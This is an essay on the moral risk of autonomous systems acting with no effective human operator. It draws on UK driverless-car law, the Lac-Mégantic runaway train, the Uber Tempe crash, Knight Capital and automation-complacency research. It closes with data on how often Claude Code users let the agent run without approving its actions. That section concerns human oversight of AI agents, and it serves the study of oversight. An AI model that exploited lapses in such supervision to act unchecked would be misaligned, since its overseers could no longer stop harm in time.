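# Autonomous systems without an operator present: the moral risk of unattended accidents and wrongdoing

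## Operated and autonomous machines, and the argument about absence

A hand-held electric drill turns only while somebody squeezes its trigger, so once the user puts it down, it cannot hurt anyone until somebody picks it up again. A driverless car on its way to collect a passenger steers, brakes and changes lanes with nobody aboard.

A drill and a driverless car can both injure people. The drill always has an operator, who can feel the bit slip and let go. When the car makes a mistake, there may be no one to see the danger or stop the car. Ethicists of technology ask whether that absence is a moral risk in itself, beyond how often the machine goes wrong. The question is older than driverless cars, and it now extends to weapons and to software that acts on its owner's behalf.

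### Operators, and machines that do without them

An *operator* is a person who controls or supervises a machine while it runs and can stop it. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) describes three levels of human control over unmanned military vehicles. Under direct control, the operator steers. Under "management by consent", the system proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under "management by exemption", the system starts the action at once, and the operator can only override it. All three levels have an operator in this sense.

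An *operated machine*, whether simple or complex, does its work only while an operator controls it. The drill is one, and so is a surgical robot whose arms copy the movements of a surgeon's hands.

An *automatic device* gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, and a spring gun fires when somebody walks into its wire. Neither needs an operator, so machines that work in a person's absence are nothing new. At the National Academy of Engineering forum, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, cited the unmanned balloons carrying explosives that Austrian forces used to attack Venice in 1849. He counted the balloons as automation, which he defined as anything that does all or part of a job that a human operator did or conceivably could do. He considered an autonomous system to be simply a highly automated one. On that view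 the balloon and the driverless car differ only in degree, which overlooks the fact that nothing aboard the balloon selected what to do, as a driverless car does.

An *autonomous system* selects and carries out its actions without needing a person to control or watch it. A self-driving car, for example, picks a speed, a lane and a gap in the traffic to suit a street that its engineers may never have seen. Published definitions differ in wording but repeatedly mention the absence of human supervision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) defines an autonomous system as one capable, "to a certain extent", of unsupervised operation and decision-making. *Moral Machines* (Wallach and Allen) treats "independence from direct human oversight" as crucial. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026)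 describes such a system as performing core tasks that normally call for human judgment "without contemporaneous human input or oversight".

People design the car, test it and send it out, so they have a great deal of influence over what it does. But they may lack contemporaneous influence, meaning influence at the moment the car acts.

Charisi and colleagues also give a reason why the matter has become pressing. Industrial robots, automated trains and programmable household appliances have had some autonomy for about fifty years, but in their account these machines either worked apart from people or could not do damage. A fence around a robot makes it less important for somebody to stand beside it, but driverless vehicles are heavy and fast, and no fence separates them from people.

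### Autonomy without self-legislation

Philosophers used the word "autonomy" long before engineers did, and they meant something more demanding by it. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, traces the contrast to the Greek. "Autonomy" contains *nomos*, law, and a strictly autonomous being prescribes the laws that govern its own actions, whereas an automaton moves by itself but follows a program that came from outside. Some philosophers therefore complain that calling vehicles "autonomous" confuses autonomy with automaticity. Spiegel thinks the boundary is fluid, since a learning algorithm works more independently of its programmers than a coffee machine does, but she finds no evidence that any AI is autonomous in the sense of being responsible for what it does.

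Wheeler draws a similar distinction in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI. He takes from Margaret Boden the idea that autonomy comes in degrees, along three dimensions: how far an entity's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose from within it, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. A fully autonomous agent would also have to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in the light of evidence. Wheeler contrasts this with a "milder sense" in which a system is autonomous simply because people cede a significant degree of control to it in some domain. His examples are self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

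Only the milder sense matters for the argument about absence. Whether anyone could have stopped a car from hitting a cyclist depends on who was watching and what they could do, whether or not the car had a plan of life. Wood and Rebera deny that machines "decide" or "choose" at all, and hold that they execute processes in line with their programming or construction. Describing a system as selecting its actions is compatible with that view, because "selecting" here means only that the system's own workings, and no person at the time, determine which of several actions it takes.

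### A legal test for driverless vehicles

British law contains a short and fairly exact version of this idea. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), recommended a statutory test for self-driving, and Parliament enacted one in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under section 1(5), which did not come into force at Royal Assent, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if two things are true:

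- equipment of the vehicle, and not an individual, controls its motion;
- no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

The second condition requires that there be no operator. Suppose a car steers and brakes for itself on a motorway while a person in the driving seat watches the road, ready to take the wheel. The car meets the first condition because equipment controls it. But the person can see a lorry swerve and respond, which makes them an operator even with both hands in their lap. If the law classified cars only by what turns the steering wheel, this car would be in the same class as one with no such person.

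The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission described the step from driver assistance to self-driving as a "conceptual leap". Driver assistance, however advanced, relies on a human to monitor the road and respond to events. Once a feature counts as self-driving, the person in the seat may relax and look elsewhere. The commissions wanted a sharp line between the two partly because of what they called the "problem of passivity". Research on human factors shows that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take an active part in it.

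A person can therefore sit in a self-driving car without being its operator. The commissions accepted that the car might issue a "transition demand", a signal for the occupant to take over. The signal must be clear, engage more than one of the senses, and leave enough time to respond. Reviews suggested that ten seconds may be enough, though this depends heavily on circumstances. If the occupant fails to respond, the car should at least come to a controlled stop in its lane. Without such a demand, the commissions did not think the occupant should have to react to anything, even a burst tyre or an ambulance siren.

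Whether anyone is monitoring a vehicle is a different question from whether anyone needs to. The wording of section 1(5) concerns the first. According to the official notes on the Act, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a vehicle does not count as capable of travelling autonomously if it requires an individual to monitor it for the sake of safety or legality. If the driver of an assisted car falls asleep, the car becomes unattended, since nobody is in a position to step in. It does not become an autonomous system, because it still needs someone to monitor it.

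The Act provides for a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" for vehicles that will make whole journeys with no one aboard who could take over. According to *Commentary on provisions of Act*, this licence-holder has general responsibility for detecting and resolving problems during a journey. The term "operator" can be confusing here, because this oversight need not involve anyone who watches the road and can brake, so the licence-holder may have no operator, in the ordinary sense, for any of its vehicles.

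### Accidents and wrongdoing

An operator can prevent two sorts of bad outcome, accidents and wrongdoing. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, as when a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian it failed to detect. *Wrongdoing* is an act that breaches a duty or a right, such as a drone filming a family through their bedroom window, even if the drone touches no one and works as designed. The two can coincide, for example when a drunk driver hits a cyclist.

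A good safety record does not settle every moral question about a machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had argued that people whose real goal is safe, reliable machines should drop the phrase "moral machines". *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) replied that safety issues and moral issues "only partially overlap". A safe robot can do its job in a way that the people involved find immoral, and a robot with excellent morals, if one existed, could still be unsafe.

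If an autonomous system is not a moral agent, it has no duties to breach, and any guilt must lie with people. The Act offers a way to describe a machine's conduct without assuming guilt. To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel both "safely", to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. *Commentary on provisions of Act* explains that a vehicle commits an infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or would make someone liable to a penalty charge, if an individual did it. A driverless car that runs a red light on an empty road has therefore committed an infraction without causing an accident. The same comparison works outside traffic law. If a machine does something that would be trespass or theft if a person did it, one can call it wrongdoing in that sense without deciding who is responsible.

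### A warning from 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw much of this problem before there were driverless cars. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the comfortable belief of the time that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He had in mind checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of training. He thought such a machine, even if it never matched human intelligence, could work so quickly that people might understand what it was doing only after it had finished.

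He therefore warned that if people use a machine with which they "cannot efficiently interfere" once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to gather the information they would need, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Before starting the machine, they have to take the care that an operator would have taken while it ran.

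Wiener used the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water "in his master's absence" and nearly drowns. The boy is in the room throughout and can see the water rising, but he does not know the spell that stops the broom, and the only person who does is out. In another of Wiener's examples, which does not involve speed, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and unsold stock bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In both stories, where a person is matters less than what that person knows and can do, because being present helps little unless someone can perceive a danger, understand it and act on it in time.

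### The main argument

Wiener's concern was with machines that people cannot stop in time. The argument about absence makes a broader claim, and it has five steps.

1. An operated machine works only while a person is there.
2. A person who is there can often see harm coming and stop it.
3. An autonomous system works whether or not anyone is there.
4. So an autonomous system can do harm while no one can prevent it.
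5. To remove that chance of prevention is a moral risk in its own right, and the *deployer*, the person or organisation that sets the system to work, must justify it.

The first and third steps follow almost directly from the definitions. The third also describes what buyers want, since, as Wheeler observes, a car that had to ask for a person's input before acting would defeat the purpose of building it. The second step is a claim about people, and the word "often" matters because operators sometimes fall asleep or freeze. The fourth states only what can happen, without estimating how often it does.

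Wood and Rebera come close to the middle of the argument with two cases. In the first, security staff use an object-recognition system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A staff member looks at the video, sees no weapon, and the error goes no further. In the second, the same recognition system is part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, beyond the range of its operator's connection. If it makes the same mistake, there may be no one who can halt the attack once it has begun. Wood and Rebera emphasize opaque systems, whose errors users cannot foresee, and opacity makes a last chance to intervene more valuable. But steps 1 to 4 do not depend on opacity, since a perfectly transparent machine can also hit someone while nobody is watching.

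The argument's moral force comes from its fifth step. Suppose two delivery machines injure people equally often, but only one has an operator walking beside it. On the argument about absence, the two still differ morally, because the people injured by the unattended machine never had the protection of somebody who might have stopped it, and its deployer owes an explanation of why that protection was unnecessary. Anyone who thinks that only the number of injuries counts would see no difference between the machines.

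This *missing prevention*, the lack of anyone who could stop a harm as it unfolds, differs from a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. British law on driverless cars shows how the first can occur without the second. According to *Commentary on provisions of Act*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a body legally responsible for the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs somebody over, there is an identifiable, solvent company to pursue, even if nobody could have made the car brake.

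## Dangers that act with nobody there but are not autonomous

The first step of the main argument is that an operated machine works only while a person is there. This is plainly true of a hand-held drill but less clearly true of bigger machines. A train parked on a hill, an unattended forklift or a boiler left under steam can injure somebody after the operator has left. If operated machines are also dangerous in their operators' absence, unattended harm is not unique to autonomous systems, and the argument needs a better account of what autonomy adds.

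### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

Early on 6 July 2013, an oil train with nobody aboard rolled down a hill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. It derailed in the town centre and caught fire, killing 47 people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs the sequence of failures.

The train had five locomotives and 72 tank cars, which held about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. Its only crew member, a locomotive engineer, stopped it at about 22:50 on the main track at Nantes, where the track sloped downhill at 0.92%. A colleague would take over there in the morning. The engineer applied the locomotives' air brakes, then the hand brakes on the five locomotives and on two cars that were not tank cars.

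Hand brakes are mechanical and need no power. Air brakes press on the wheels with compressed air, which slowly leaks, so an engine has to keep running to drive the compressor. Railway rules therefore required that the hand brakes hold a parked train by themselves, and that the crew test this with all the air brakes released. The engineer ran the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so he could not tell from it that the hand brakes were too weak. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* gives the company's minimum for a train of that length as nine hand brakes. Even nine would have been too few, since the full report concludes that he needed between 15 and 20 in the circumstances.

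The engineer shut down four locomotives and left the lead one running, although it was smoking heavily. Eight months earlier, the company had repaired that locomotive's engine with a material too weak for the job. The engineer and a rail traffic controller agreed to deal with the smoke in the morning. The driver of the taxi that came for the engineer noticed oil droplets landing on the windshield and questioned whether the locomotive should be left like that.

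The engineer left at about 23:30, and ten minutes later somebody reported a fire on the train. Firefighters put it out by cutting off the engine's fuel, then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, following railway instructions. The company sent a track foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives. Another controller knew that no engine was running but assumed the hand brakes were enough. The firefighters and the foreman then went home.

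The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that holding the train on the slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds, about a third of it. The air brakes at first added 215,500, for a total of 264,100. With the engine off, air leaked away at about one pound per square inch per minute. The tank cars' automatic brakes stayed off because they respond only to a pressure loss of about three pounds per square inch per minute. After an hour the locomotives' air brakes supplied only 97,400 pounds. That brought the total to 146,000, slightly less than needed, and the train began to roll. It covered about seven miles in 17 minutes and reached 65 miles per hour before 63 tank cars derailed.

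Although the train needed an engineer to haul oil, it could roll downhill without one. A machine that can do no useful work without an operator may still be able to kill people when unattended, so the first step does not show that operated machines are harmless when left alone.

The step also fails if taken literally. The engineer and the controller had agreed to leave the lead locomotive's engine running with nobody aboard. It ran until the fire, and the train's safety depended on it. According to the Board, earlier trains parked at Nantes had not run away because crews had always left a locomotive running, which also hid any badly conducted brake tests.

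### Controls that stop a machine when the operator lets go

Engineers have long tried to design machines that stop when nobody is operating them. A *dead man's control* is a handle, pedal or bar that the operator must keep holding or pressing for the machine to run. If the operator faints, falls off or walks away, a spring returns the control to its resting position and the machine stops. Trains have used such controls, and many lawnmowers have one on the handle.

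An unconscious driver slumped over a pedal can hold down a simple dead man's control, because it detects only pressure. Many locomotives therefore have a vigilance device as well. The one on the Lac-Mégantic train, a "reset safety control", would sound alarms and then apply the brakes if the engineer neither reset it nor moved the controls within a set time.

Such a device normally also applies the brakes when somebody cuts its power. The one on the lead locomotive did not, because whoever fitted it had wired it directly to the battery, so it still had power after the firefighters switched off the breakers. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested eight of the company's locomotives and found that switching off the breakers did not apply the brakes on five of them. No standard required that it should. The Board concluded that the train would probably have stayed where it was if the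 brakes had come on when the power went off.

Other equipment could have held the train without anyone present. Two of the locomotives that the engineer shut down had an auto-start system, which restarts an idle engine when air pressure falls, but shutting them down by hand disabled it. Portable wheel chocks weigh as little as 20 pounds. The siding next to the train had a derail, a device that throws a runaway vehicle off the rails before it reaches the main track, but the main track had none. The company had not assessed the risk of parking trains there and relied on a correctly performed brake test, which the Board called "a single administrative line of defence".

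### When a forklift counts as unattended

Workplace law takes a similar approach. Under section 1910.178(m)(5) of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a forklift or other powered industrial truck is unattended in either of two cases:

- the operator is 25 feet or more away, even with the truck in view;
- the operator has left the truck and cannot see it.

Before leaving a truck unattended, the operator must lower the forks fully, put the controls in neutral, shut off the power and set the brakes. On a slope, the operator must also block the wheels. An operator who gets off but stays within 25 feet, with the truck in view, must still lower the forks, put the controls in neutral and set the brakes, but may leave the power on. The Washington Administrative Code uses the same 25-foot definition of "unattended".

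An engineering company in Utah asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces the rule, whether a truck is unattended if its operator turns away for a moment to pick something up. OSHA (2018) replied that the truck would normally remain "in view" during a brief glance away, if nothing else blocked the operator's line of sight.

The rule relies little on the operator's ability to run back and intervene. Someone 20 feet away could hardly stop a falling load, so operators must lower the forks even when they stay close by. Staying near the truck lets them leave the engine on but exempts them from very little else.

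Under Rule 112 of the Canadian Rail Operating Rules, as reproduced in okthepk.ca's *Rule 112 of the CROR* (2015), equipment is unattended when no employee is close enough "to take effective action" to stop it from moving unintentionally. Compliance is harder to check than with a fixed distance, but the wording fits the purpose better because how close a person must be depends on how fast the equipment could get away.

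Other Canadian rules limit what can happen after the crew has left. Transport Canada's *Canadian Rail Operating Rules* require the crew to lock the cab of an engine left unattended outside an attended yard or terminal. They must also remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel, though some engines are exempt in freezing weather. The Railway Association of Canada's *new rail safety rules* allow a crew that is switching cars along its route to leave equipment on air brakes for at most two hours. It is unclear whether that limit is cautious enough. In tests after earlier runaways, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that air brakes leaked off after about seven hours in one case, but in another, where the brakes were in poor condition, most leaked off after about one hour.

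### Attendants at steam boilers

The fire in a boiler that supplies steam to a factory has to keep burning even when the operator is at lunch. If the water inside falls too low, the fire overheats metal that the water normally cools, and the weakened metal can burst under pressure.

Because a high-pressure boiler could cause harm on its own, many jurisdictions required a qualified attendant to stay with it for as long as it was in use. The attendant watched the water gauge and the pressure, fed in water and could put out the fire.

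Automatic controls later took over most of the attendant's tasks, and some regulators relaxed the duty. German technical rules, for example, came to allow suitably equipped boilers to run for 24 or 72 hours between an attendant's checks. Other jurisdictions still require a licensed attendant at larger plants. Where regulators allow unattended running, they typically set conditions of this sort:

- limiters, separate from the ordinary controls, cut off the burner if the water falls too low or the pressure rises too high;
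- after such a shutdown the burner stays off until a person has come to find the cause and reset it by hand;
- a trained person tests the limiters at fixed intervals.

A boiler that meets these conditions can lawfully run with nobody there. It becomes inert only when a measurement goes outside its limits. It is a second exception to the first step and, unlike the runaway train, involves no mistake by anyone.

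### What autonomy adds

Trains and boilers can also do harm unattended, so the absence of a person cannot be what distinguishes an autonomous system. Comparing four kinds of things that people leave unattended helps show what does.

A *stored hazard* is energy or poison that something holds back, such as a train on a slope or water behind a dam. Spring guns and land mines are automatic devices. A *feedback controller* repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as cruise control does with a car's speed. A thermostat by itself is an automatic switch, but a thermostat connected to a heater forms a simple feedback controller, because the heater changes the temperature that the thermostat measures. Other systems choose their own means to a goal, as a driverless car does when it drives to an address.

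| | Does it move towards new people? | How many kinds of situation does it meet? | Could the deployer foresee the particular act? | Does it continue after the first harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored hazard** | Only along a path set by its surroundings | Few: whatever can release it | Yes, but not when | Usually only until its energy runs out |
| **Automatic device** | Usually not | One: its trigger | Yes, but not when or to whom | Often not, until somebody resets it |
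| **Feedback controller** | Only if it is part of something that moves | Many, but it registers only what it measures | Mostly | Yes, while it has power |
| **System that chooses its means** | Often, as part of its job | No fixed number | The kind of act, but often not the particular one | Yes, unless it detects the harm and its design makes it stop |

The train at Lac-Mégantic went over 13 level crossings and moved towards new people, but it could go only where the rails led. Anyone with a map could have listed the places at risk before the engineer parked it. A delivery robot, by contrast, goes to whatever street the next customer lives on, so its deployer cannot list in advance the people it will be among. A software agent can reach strangers without moving, by sending them messages.

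Basic cruise control is a feedback controller that measures only speed, so it holds the same speed up a hill, into a headwind and towards a stationary lorry. This also makes it easy to predict, and a driver knows to brake for the lorry. The designers of a driverless car have to prepare it for the lorry, and also for a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

It is harder to settle whether a deployer can foresee what such a system will do. At the National Academy of Engineering forum, Patrick Lin, who directs a research group on ethics and emerging sciences at California Polytechnic State University, argued that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", and that law and ethics treat premeditated acts differently from others. If a programmer writes that a car should swerve towards the larger of two vehicles, the swerve is more foreseeable than anything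 a startled human driver does. But Murray, Rushby and Sanchez (2022), in *Controlling Smart Technology*, point out that designers of highly intelligent machines cannot know the particular circumstances that may arise, and conclude that the built-in constraints must be general. They had machines more advanced than today's cars in mind, but the point also applies to cars. A programmer can premeditate a rule without foreseeing the particular situations in which the car will apply it. If a system has learned its behaviour from examples, there may be no written rule to premeditate.

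Lin also gave an example that doesn't fit neatly into the table. Two pricing bots on Amazon bid against each other until a textbook cost millions of dollars. Such bots can be very simple, each applying a fixed formula to the other's price to set its own. Neither would then be choosing its means, yet the result would surprise both sellers. Unforeseen acts can therefore come from interactions between simple devices as well as from autonomy.

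Stored hazards, too, can continue to cause harm after the first accident. At Lac-Mégantic the locomotives separated from the tank cars and ran on through the town, and the front section came to rest on an uphill slope. About 90 minutes later, during the evacuation, it rolled back towards the centre and hit the section behind it. But the locomotives could roll only so far. An autonomous system with a flawed way of recognising pedestrians can carry that flaw from one journey to the next, and so can every vehicle with the same software.

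Each column of the table shows a difference of degree, and feedback controllers often fall in the middle. This partly supports Ito's view that an autonomous system is a highly automated one. The combination matters more than any single column, because a deployer is much less able to prepare for each harm when a system goes among new people, meets situations nobody listed and keeps operating afterwards.

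The ability to select an action can also prevent harm. The runaway train could not have braked for a child on one of those crossings, but a driverless car may. The comparison is therefore no reason to think that autonomous systems injure more people than stored hazards do. It is relevant to how well a deployer can guard against particular harms before leaving. With a parked train, the deployer can do this fairly easily by chocking the wheels.

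### The first step corrected

Controls that stop when released, the forklift rule and the rules on parked trains share an assumption about what an operated machine should do when its operator leaves, which is nothing. The first step of the argument should refer to that assumption:

*People normally intend an operated machine to be inert when they leave it alone, so if it then does harm, this is a sign that somebody failed to make it safe. They intend an autonomous system to act while unattended, so it can do harm without any such lapse.*

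The lapse can be someone else's rather than the operator's. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada listed 18 causes and contributing factors in the Lac-Mégantic accident, including the company's poor training and the regulator's failure to follow up on known problems. A lapse can also occur without breaking a rule. The Board found that leaving trains unattended on the slope complied with the regulations. Harm suggests a lapse but doesn't prove one, because a vandal or an earthquake can release a machine that its operator secured properly.

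The word "normally" leaves room for the boiler, which is meant to work unattended although it makes no choices. That makes it more like a driverless car, or a train designed to run without staff, than a parked forklift. Regulators set conditions that the owner of a boiler had to meet before the attendant could leave, rather than waiting for an explosion and then looking for whoever had been careless. The fifth step of the main argument places the same kind of burden on the deployer of an autonomous system, so this demand for justification existed before autonomous systems did.

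A fault is also easier to detect in a parked train than in a driverless car. A parked train should not move, and the Board described an upgraded vigilance device that sounds an alarm at half a mile per hour and then applies the brakes. No test that simple works for a driverless car, because it is supposed to move. To recognise a fault before it hurts somebody, a person or device has to judge whether the car is behaving as it should on that particular street.

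## What a person must be able to do to count as present

The second step of the main argument is that a person who is present can often see harm coming and stop it. The firefighters and the track foreman at Nantes stood beside the train about an hour before it ran away, but they could do nothing because they did not know its brakes were losing their grip. The step therefore needs a stricter idea of presence than being physically there.

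A person has *effective presence* if they can perceive and understand a danger in time to act, and have the means, authority and will to do so. A machine is *unattended* if it runs while nobody meets those conditions, even if people are nearby.

### The five conditions

The person must be able to sense a danger, either directly or through an instrument. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen showed an error, as if no dose had been given. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of who takes the blame when automated systems fail, Elish (2019) points out that the technician could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain.

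Noticing signs of danger does little good if a person misreads them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The operators had plenty of alarms, but they had to infer the water level from a separate tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, as Elish recounts.

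The person also has to act in time, which depends on the machine as well as human reflexes. A driver who brakes the instant a child steps out may still hit the child, because the car needs distance to stop.

Means and authority often go together, but a person can have one without the other. A bus passenger who sees the driver nod off may have no brake within reach. The taxi driver at Nantes had doubts about the smoking locomotive, but he had no say over how a railway parked its trains. A junior employee may have a stop button on the desk but lack real authority to use it, if they would be fired for pressing it in a false alarm.

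Finally, the person must be willing to prevent harm. A guard who has taken a bribe may see a theft, understand what is happening and be able to stop it, but still let it happen. Someone who flies a drone up to a bedroom window may meet every other condition and be the wrongdoer. An operator therefore protects better against accidents than against wrongdoing that the operator intends.

None of these conditions mentions distance. A pilot in a control room can meet all five from hundreds of miles away, as long as the cameras show enough and the commands arrive quickly enough. A passenger asleep in the back of a car meets none of them. (Remote assistance, where a distant person only advises a system, usually when it asks for help, is a weaker arrangement than remote piloting.)

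All five conditions must hold at the same moment and for the same danger, so small weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds nine times out of ten when the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the person notices only one danger in ten and the other figures stay the same, the chance falls to about 7%. A supervisor who is excellent in four respects can therefore still be nearly useless if they are weak in the fifth.

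### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

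| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 45 miles per hour | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object about 350 feet ahead | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, so that an attentive driver would normally see the woman | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
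| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at about 39 miles per hour | Begins to steer left |

The driving system never identified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between labelling her "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had built in the one-second delay partly to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres and partly to let the operator take over if the danger was real. After that second the car still did not brake as hard as its design allowed, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

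The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of it looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

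The condition that failed was perception. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and the authority to use them, and she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. She tried to steer away once she saw the woman, which suggests she was willing to act, but by then she had no time left. A person who would brake for a pedestrian without hesitation may find it very hard to keep their eyes on a road where nothing happens, though one could also say that somebody who watches television at work is unwilling to do the job.

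So the car was unattended for about five seconds, even though somebody was in the driver's seat. It was not fully autonomous, because its designers relied on a person to handle emergencies. In that respect it was like the assisted car whose driver falls asleep.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, were looking at the trouble almost from the start, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings, and paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

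Knight's order router broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A marker on certain new orders switched this function on. The function should have stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved the step that counted the shares and never retested the old code.

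When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

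Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the router and the old function. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit or give automatic warnings, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

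Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but did not understand it. It was also unclear whether they had the authority to shut the system off. The SEC found that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and Knight had given them none. The router handled at least one per cent of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it over a false alarm would have been expensive. That cost is fairly easy to justify when an employee knows what the fault is, but an employee who is still guessing may reasonably want permission before risking the firm's business.

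Knight had forty-five minutes, much longer than the few seconds in Tempe, but for most of that morning its trades piled up faster than its staff could trace them. Wiener had warned of much the same situation, in which a machine finishes before people can work out what it is doing.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a laboratory test of the kind of watching that radar operators had done during the war. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when it did. They had nothing else to do for two hours, but they missed more jumps after the first half-hour.

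In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to factories and power stations. She observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person to monitor the automatic system and to take over or call for help when it fails. Citing Mackworth's work, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A 2020 blog post about her paper, also called *Ironies of automation*, recommends that passage to anyone who plans to have a human driver rescue a self-driving car in an emergency.

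*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates another of her points. People install an automatic controller because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then ask the same operator to check that it is working properly.

Taking over is at least as hard as watching. When people ran industrial plants by hand, some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time and must act on very little information. By comparison, the ten seconds that may be enough for a driver to respond to a transition demand seem short. A driver who takes the wheel in that time may not yet understand what is happening on the road.

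The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how a handover from automation to people can fail. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and primary control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people aboard died. Elish notes that the two younger pilots had flown mostly Airbus aircraft, in which pilots spend more time monitoring systems than flying. The pilots had the time and the controls to recover, but they did not understand what was happening, perhaps partly because they had too little practice at flying the plane themselves.

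The NTSB reviewed research on *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system less well than one should. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so they tend to supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable. The NTSB also listed driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes involving cars with driver assistance in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Crash investigations provide little evidence of how often drivers catch an error in time, because there is no crash to investigate when a driver brakes successfully.

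### How closely people supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools, for example by running commands on a computer. One way to supervise an agent is to require the user's approval before each command. The user then has nearly everything that was missing in Tempe and at Knight. The screen shows the proposed command, the agent waits as long as the user likes, and one click refuses it. If users still approve dangerous commands, it is probably not because they lack time or authority.

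Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

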